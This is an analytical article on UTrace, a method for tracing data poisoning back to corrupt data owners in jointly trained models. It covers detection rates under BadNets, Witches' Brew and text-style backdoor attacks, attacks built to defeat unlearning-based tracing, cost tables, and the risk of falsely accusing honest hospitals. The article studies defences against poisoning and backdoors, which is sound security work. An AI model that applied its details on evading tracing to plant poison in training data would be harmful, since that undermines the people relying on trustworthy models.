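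BadNets is also an easy case for tracing, because a single corrupt owner contributes 2,500 poisoned pictures, half as many as the average owner's entire dataset of 5,000. In the digit experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, 100 poisoned pictures were enough for an attack to succeed.

Detection gets worse with more corrupt owners partly because they divide the same amount of poison among them. Under Witches' Brew, each of four corrupt owners has only about 125 poisoned pictures. The results for this attack seem to come from 24 trials, so the 50% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

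UTrace ranked owners more reliably than it accused them. In every trial of the Witches' Brew attack, the top-ranked owner was corrupt, even with four corrupt owners, when UTrace accused nobody. An investigator who already knew that the model was poisoned would have started with a corrupt owner. But some owner always ranks first, even when poisoning didn't cause the error.

UTrace's advantage over unlearning depends on the data and the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, unlearning ranked the owners perfectly under every attack tested, and UTrace did slightly worse. UTrace did much better against a backdoor that relies on writing style in film reviews (81% of corrupt owners found, compared with 5%) and against a backdoor in a malware detector (98% compared with 6%). When eight of 20 owners were corrupt, UTrace found 43% of the corrupt owners under BadNets and 60% under the subpopulation attack.

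Rose and colleagues also designed attacks to exploit weaknesses in approximate unlearning. Under the most effective attack, with one corrupt owner, unlearning ranked the owners hardly better than at random. Unlearning found the corrupt owner in 0.6% of cases, while UTrace did so in 99.8%. With four corrupt owners, UTrace still found 90% of them.

The UTrace paper does not test attacks designed against UTrace in the same way, although it assumes that the attacker knows how the tracing works. It acknowledges that poison might influence the model indirectly, without gradients that resemble the error's. The choice of checkpoints could also matter if the model learns the poison very early or very late. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value after ten of the thirty passes, so any checkpoint after that counted for much less. The good results against unlearning-specific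 attacks therefore don't show how UTrace would fare against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### Weeks of preparation, then minutes or hours

Camel and UTrace do most of their computation before anyone reports an error. Camel prepares one unlearned model per owner, while UTrace computes and compresses the gradients of all training records. The table gives the times for CIFAR-10.

| Work | Security | UTrace | Camel |
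|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, local network | Semi-honest | 374 hours | 696 hours |
| Preparation, local network | Malicious | 1,372 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One trace, local network | Semi-honest | 44–48 seconds | Not reported |
| One trace, local network | Malicious | 187–217 seconds | 27 seconds |
| One trace, simulated wide-area network | Semi-honest | 105–106 minutes | Not reported |
| One trace, simulated wide-area network | Malicious | 370–374 minutes | 73 minutes |

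Camel's preparation takes about as long as training the model. UTrace's takes about half as long, but that is still 16 days with semi-honest security and 57 days with malicious security. The owners have to do this preparation whether or not an attack happens. Camel then traces faster because it makes one prediction per owner, and there were only ten owners, while UTrace has to run the suspicious picture through all 50 checkpoints.

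### Accusing an honest owner

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, tracing every error can produce more false accusations than correct ones, because most errors have nothing to do with poisoning. Suppose the ten hospitals' model makes 5,000 errors in a year, five of which come from a backdoor. If the rate applies to each owner separately, tracing an ordinary error leads to an accusation about 1% of the time. Tracing all 5,000 errors would then produce about five correct accusations and 50 false ones. If doctors first narrow the errors down to 50 suspicious cases that include the five, the expected number of false accusations falls to about 0.5, so each accusation is much more likely to be correct.

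Tracing several failures to the same owner is weaker evidence against that owner than it seems. If one hospital treats nearly all patients with a rare condition, its records have the most influence on how the model classifies such patients. When the model misclassifies several of them, the trace may point to that hospital each time, even if its records are accurate. The experiments provide little evidence about this problem because the data owners in them had almost the same mix of classes.

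Setting the threshold is also harder in practice. Rose and colleagues trained clean models and looked at the scores that ordinary errors produced. Hospitals that train under MPC don't know which of their data is clean, and each extra training run could take weeks. They could calibrate the threshold on public data, but the false-positive rate on their own data might then be different.

UTrace measures influence, so it can't distinguish poison from honest labelling mistakes. It can also point to an innocent owner who holds poison that someone else created, such as a bank whose accounts received payments containing a corrupt bank's trigger.

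If a dishonest server tampered with the training, as in the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, there may be no poisoned record. The trace would still rank the data owners and put one at the top.

### Dishonest error reports

Rose and colleagues assume that the clients who report errors are honest. A dishonest client could try to make the trace incriminate a competitor by picking a picture that resembles the competitor's records and claiming that the model misclassified it. The client could also flood the service with reports. On a wide-area network with malicious security, a trace takes more than six hours, so four reports would keep the servers busy for a day.

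Rose and colleagues suggest adding commitments to deal with such clients. Receipts like Arc's would stop invented answers, but they wouldn't prove that an answer was wrong. For a skin lesion, someone would have to confirm the diagnosis, for example with a laboratory report.

A client who reports only real errors can still choose which ones to report. If each ordinary error has a 1% chance of leading to an accusation, a client who reports 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one hospital accused, assuming the results are independent. The hospitals could limit the number of reports per client, or require a doctor to approve each one.

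The results of a trace can also leak information. UTrace gives the ranking to the model owners, who might submit a patient's picture to see which hospital ranks first. Hiding the scores of individual records helps, but when $k$ is small, an owner's score depends on only a few records, and with $k=1$ it is the score of a single record.

### From a score to a penalty

Rose's lecture slides on *Poison Forensics* define digital forensics as collecting, preserving and analysing digital data in a way that makes it admissible in court. Commitments like Arc's help with preservation. UTrace does the analysis, but its result is a statistical score computed from records that the judge and the other hospitals can't see. The score alone would be a weak basis for a claim of sabotage.

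It could justify an inspection. The hospitals could agree in advance that an accused owner must open its dataset to a neutral expert. The servers could also reveal to the owner which of its records scored highest, since it already has those records. The expert would then start with 32 pictures instead of 5,000. These would probably show the trigger and the false labels of a simple backdoor, but for clean-label poison the expert would need the original images for comparison.

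An inspection is possible only if the owner still has its data. UTrace can trace an error after an owner has deleted everything, but then no data remains to confirm or refute the accusation. Hospitals that must delete patient records would have to decide whether a neutral party may keep a copy for disputes. It is also unclear whether the law would let the servers keep gradients computed from those records.

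Even a confirmed trigger doesn't prove the hospital put it there. An outsider may have broken into its systems, or the hospital may have bought the pictures from a supplier. A contract could hold owners responsible for their data regardless of intent, but this would also penalise careless labelling and might discourage small hospitals from joining. Leaving the accused owner's data out of the next training run is a milder penalty that requires less proof.
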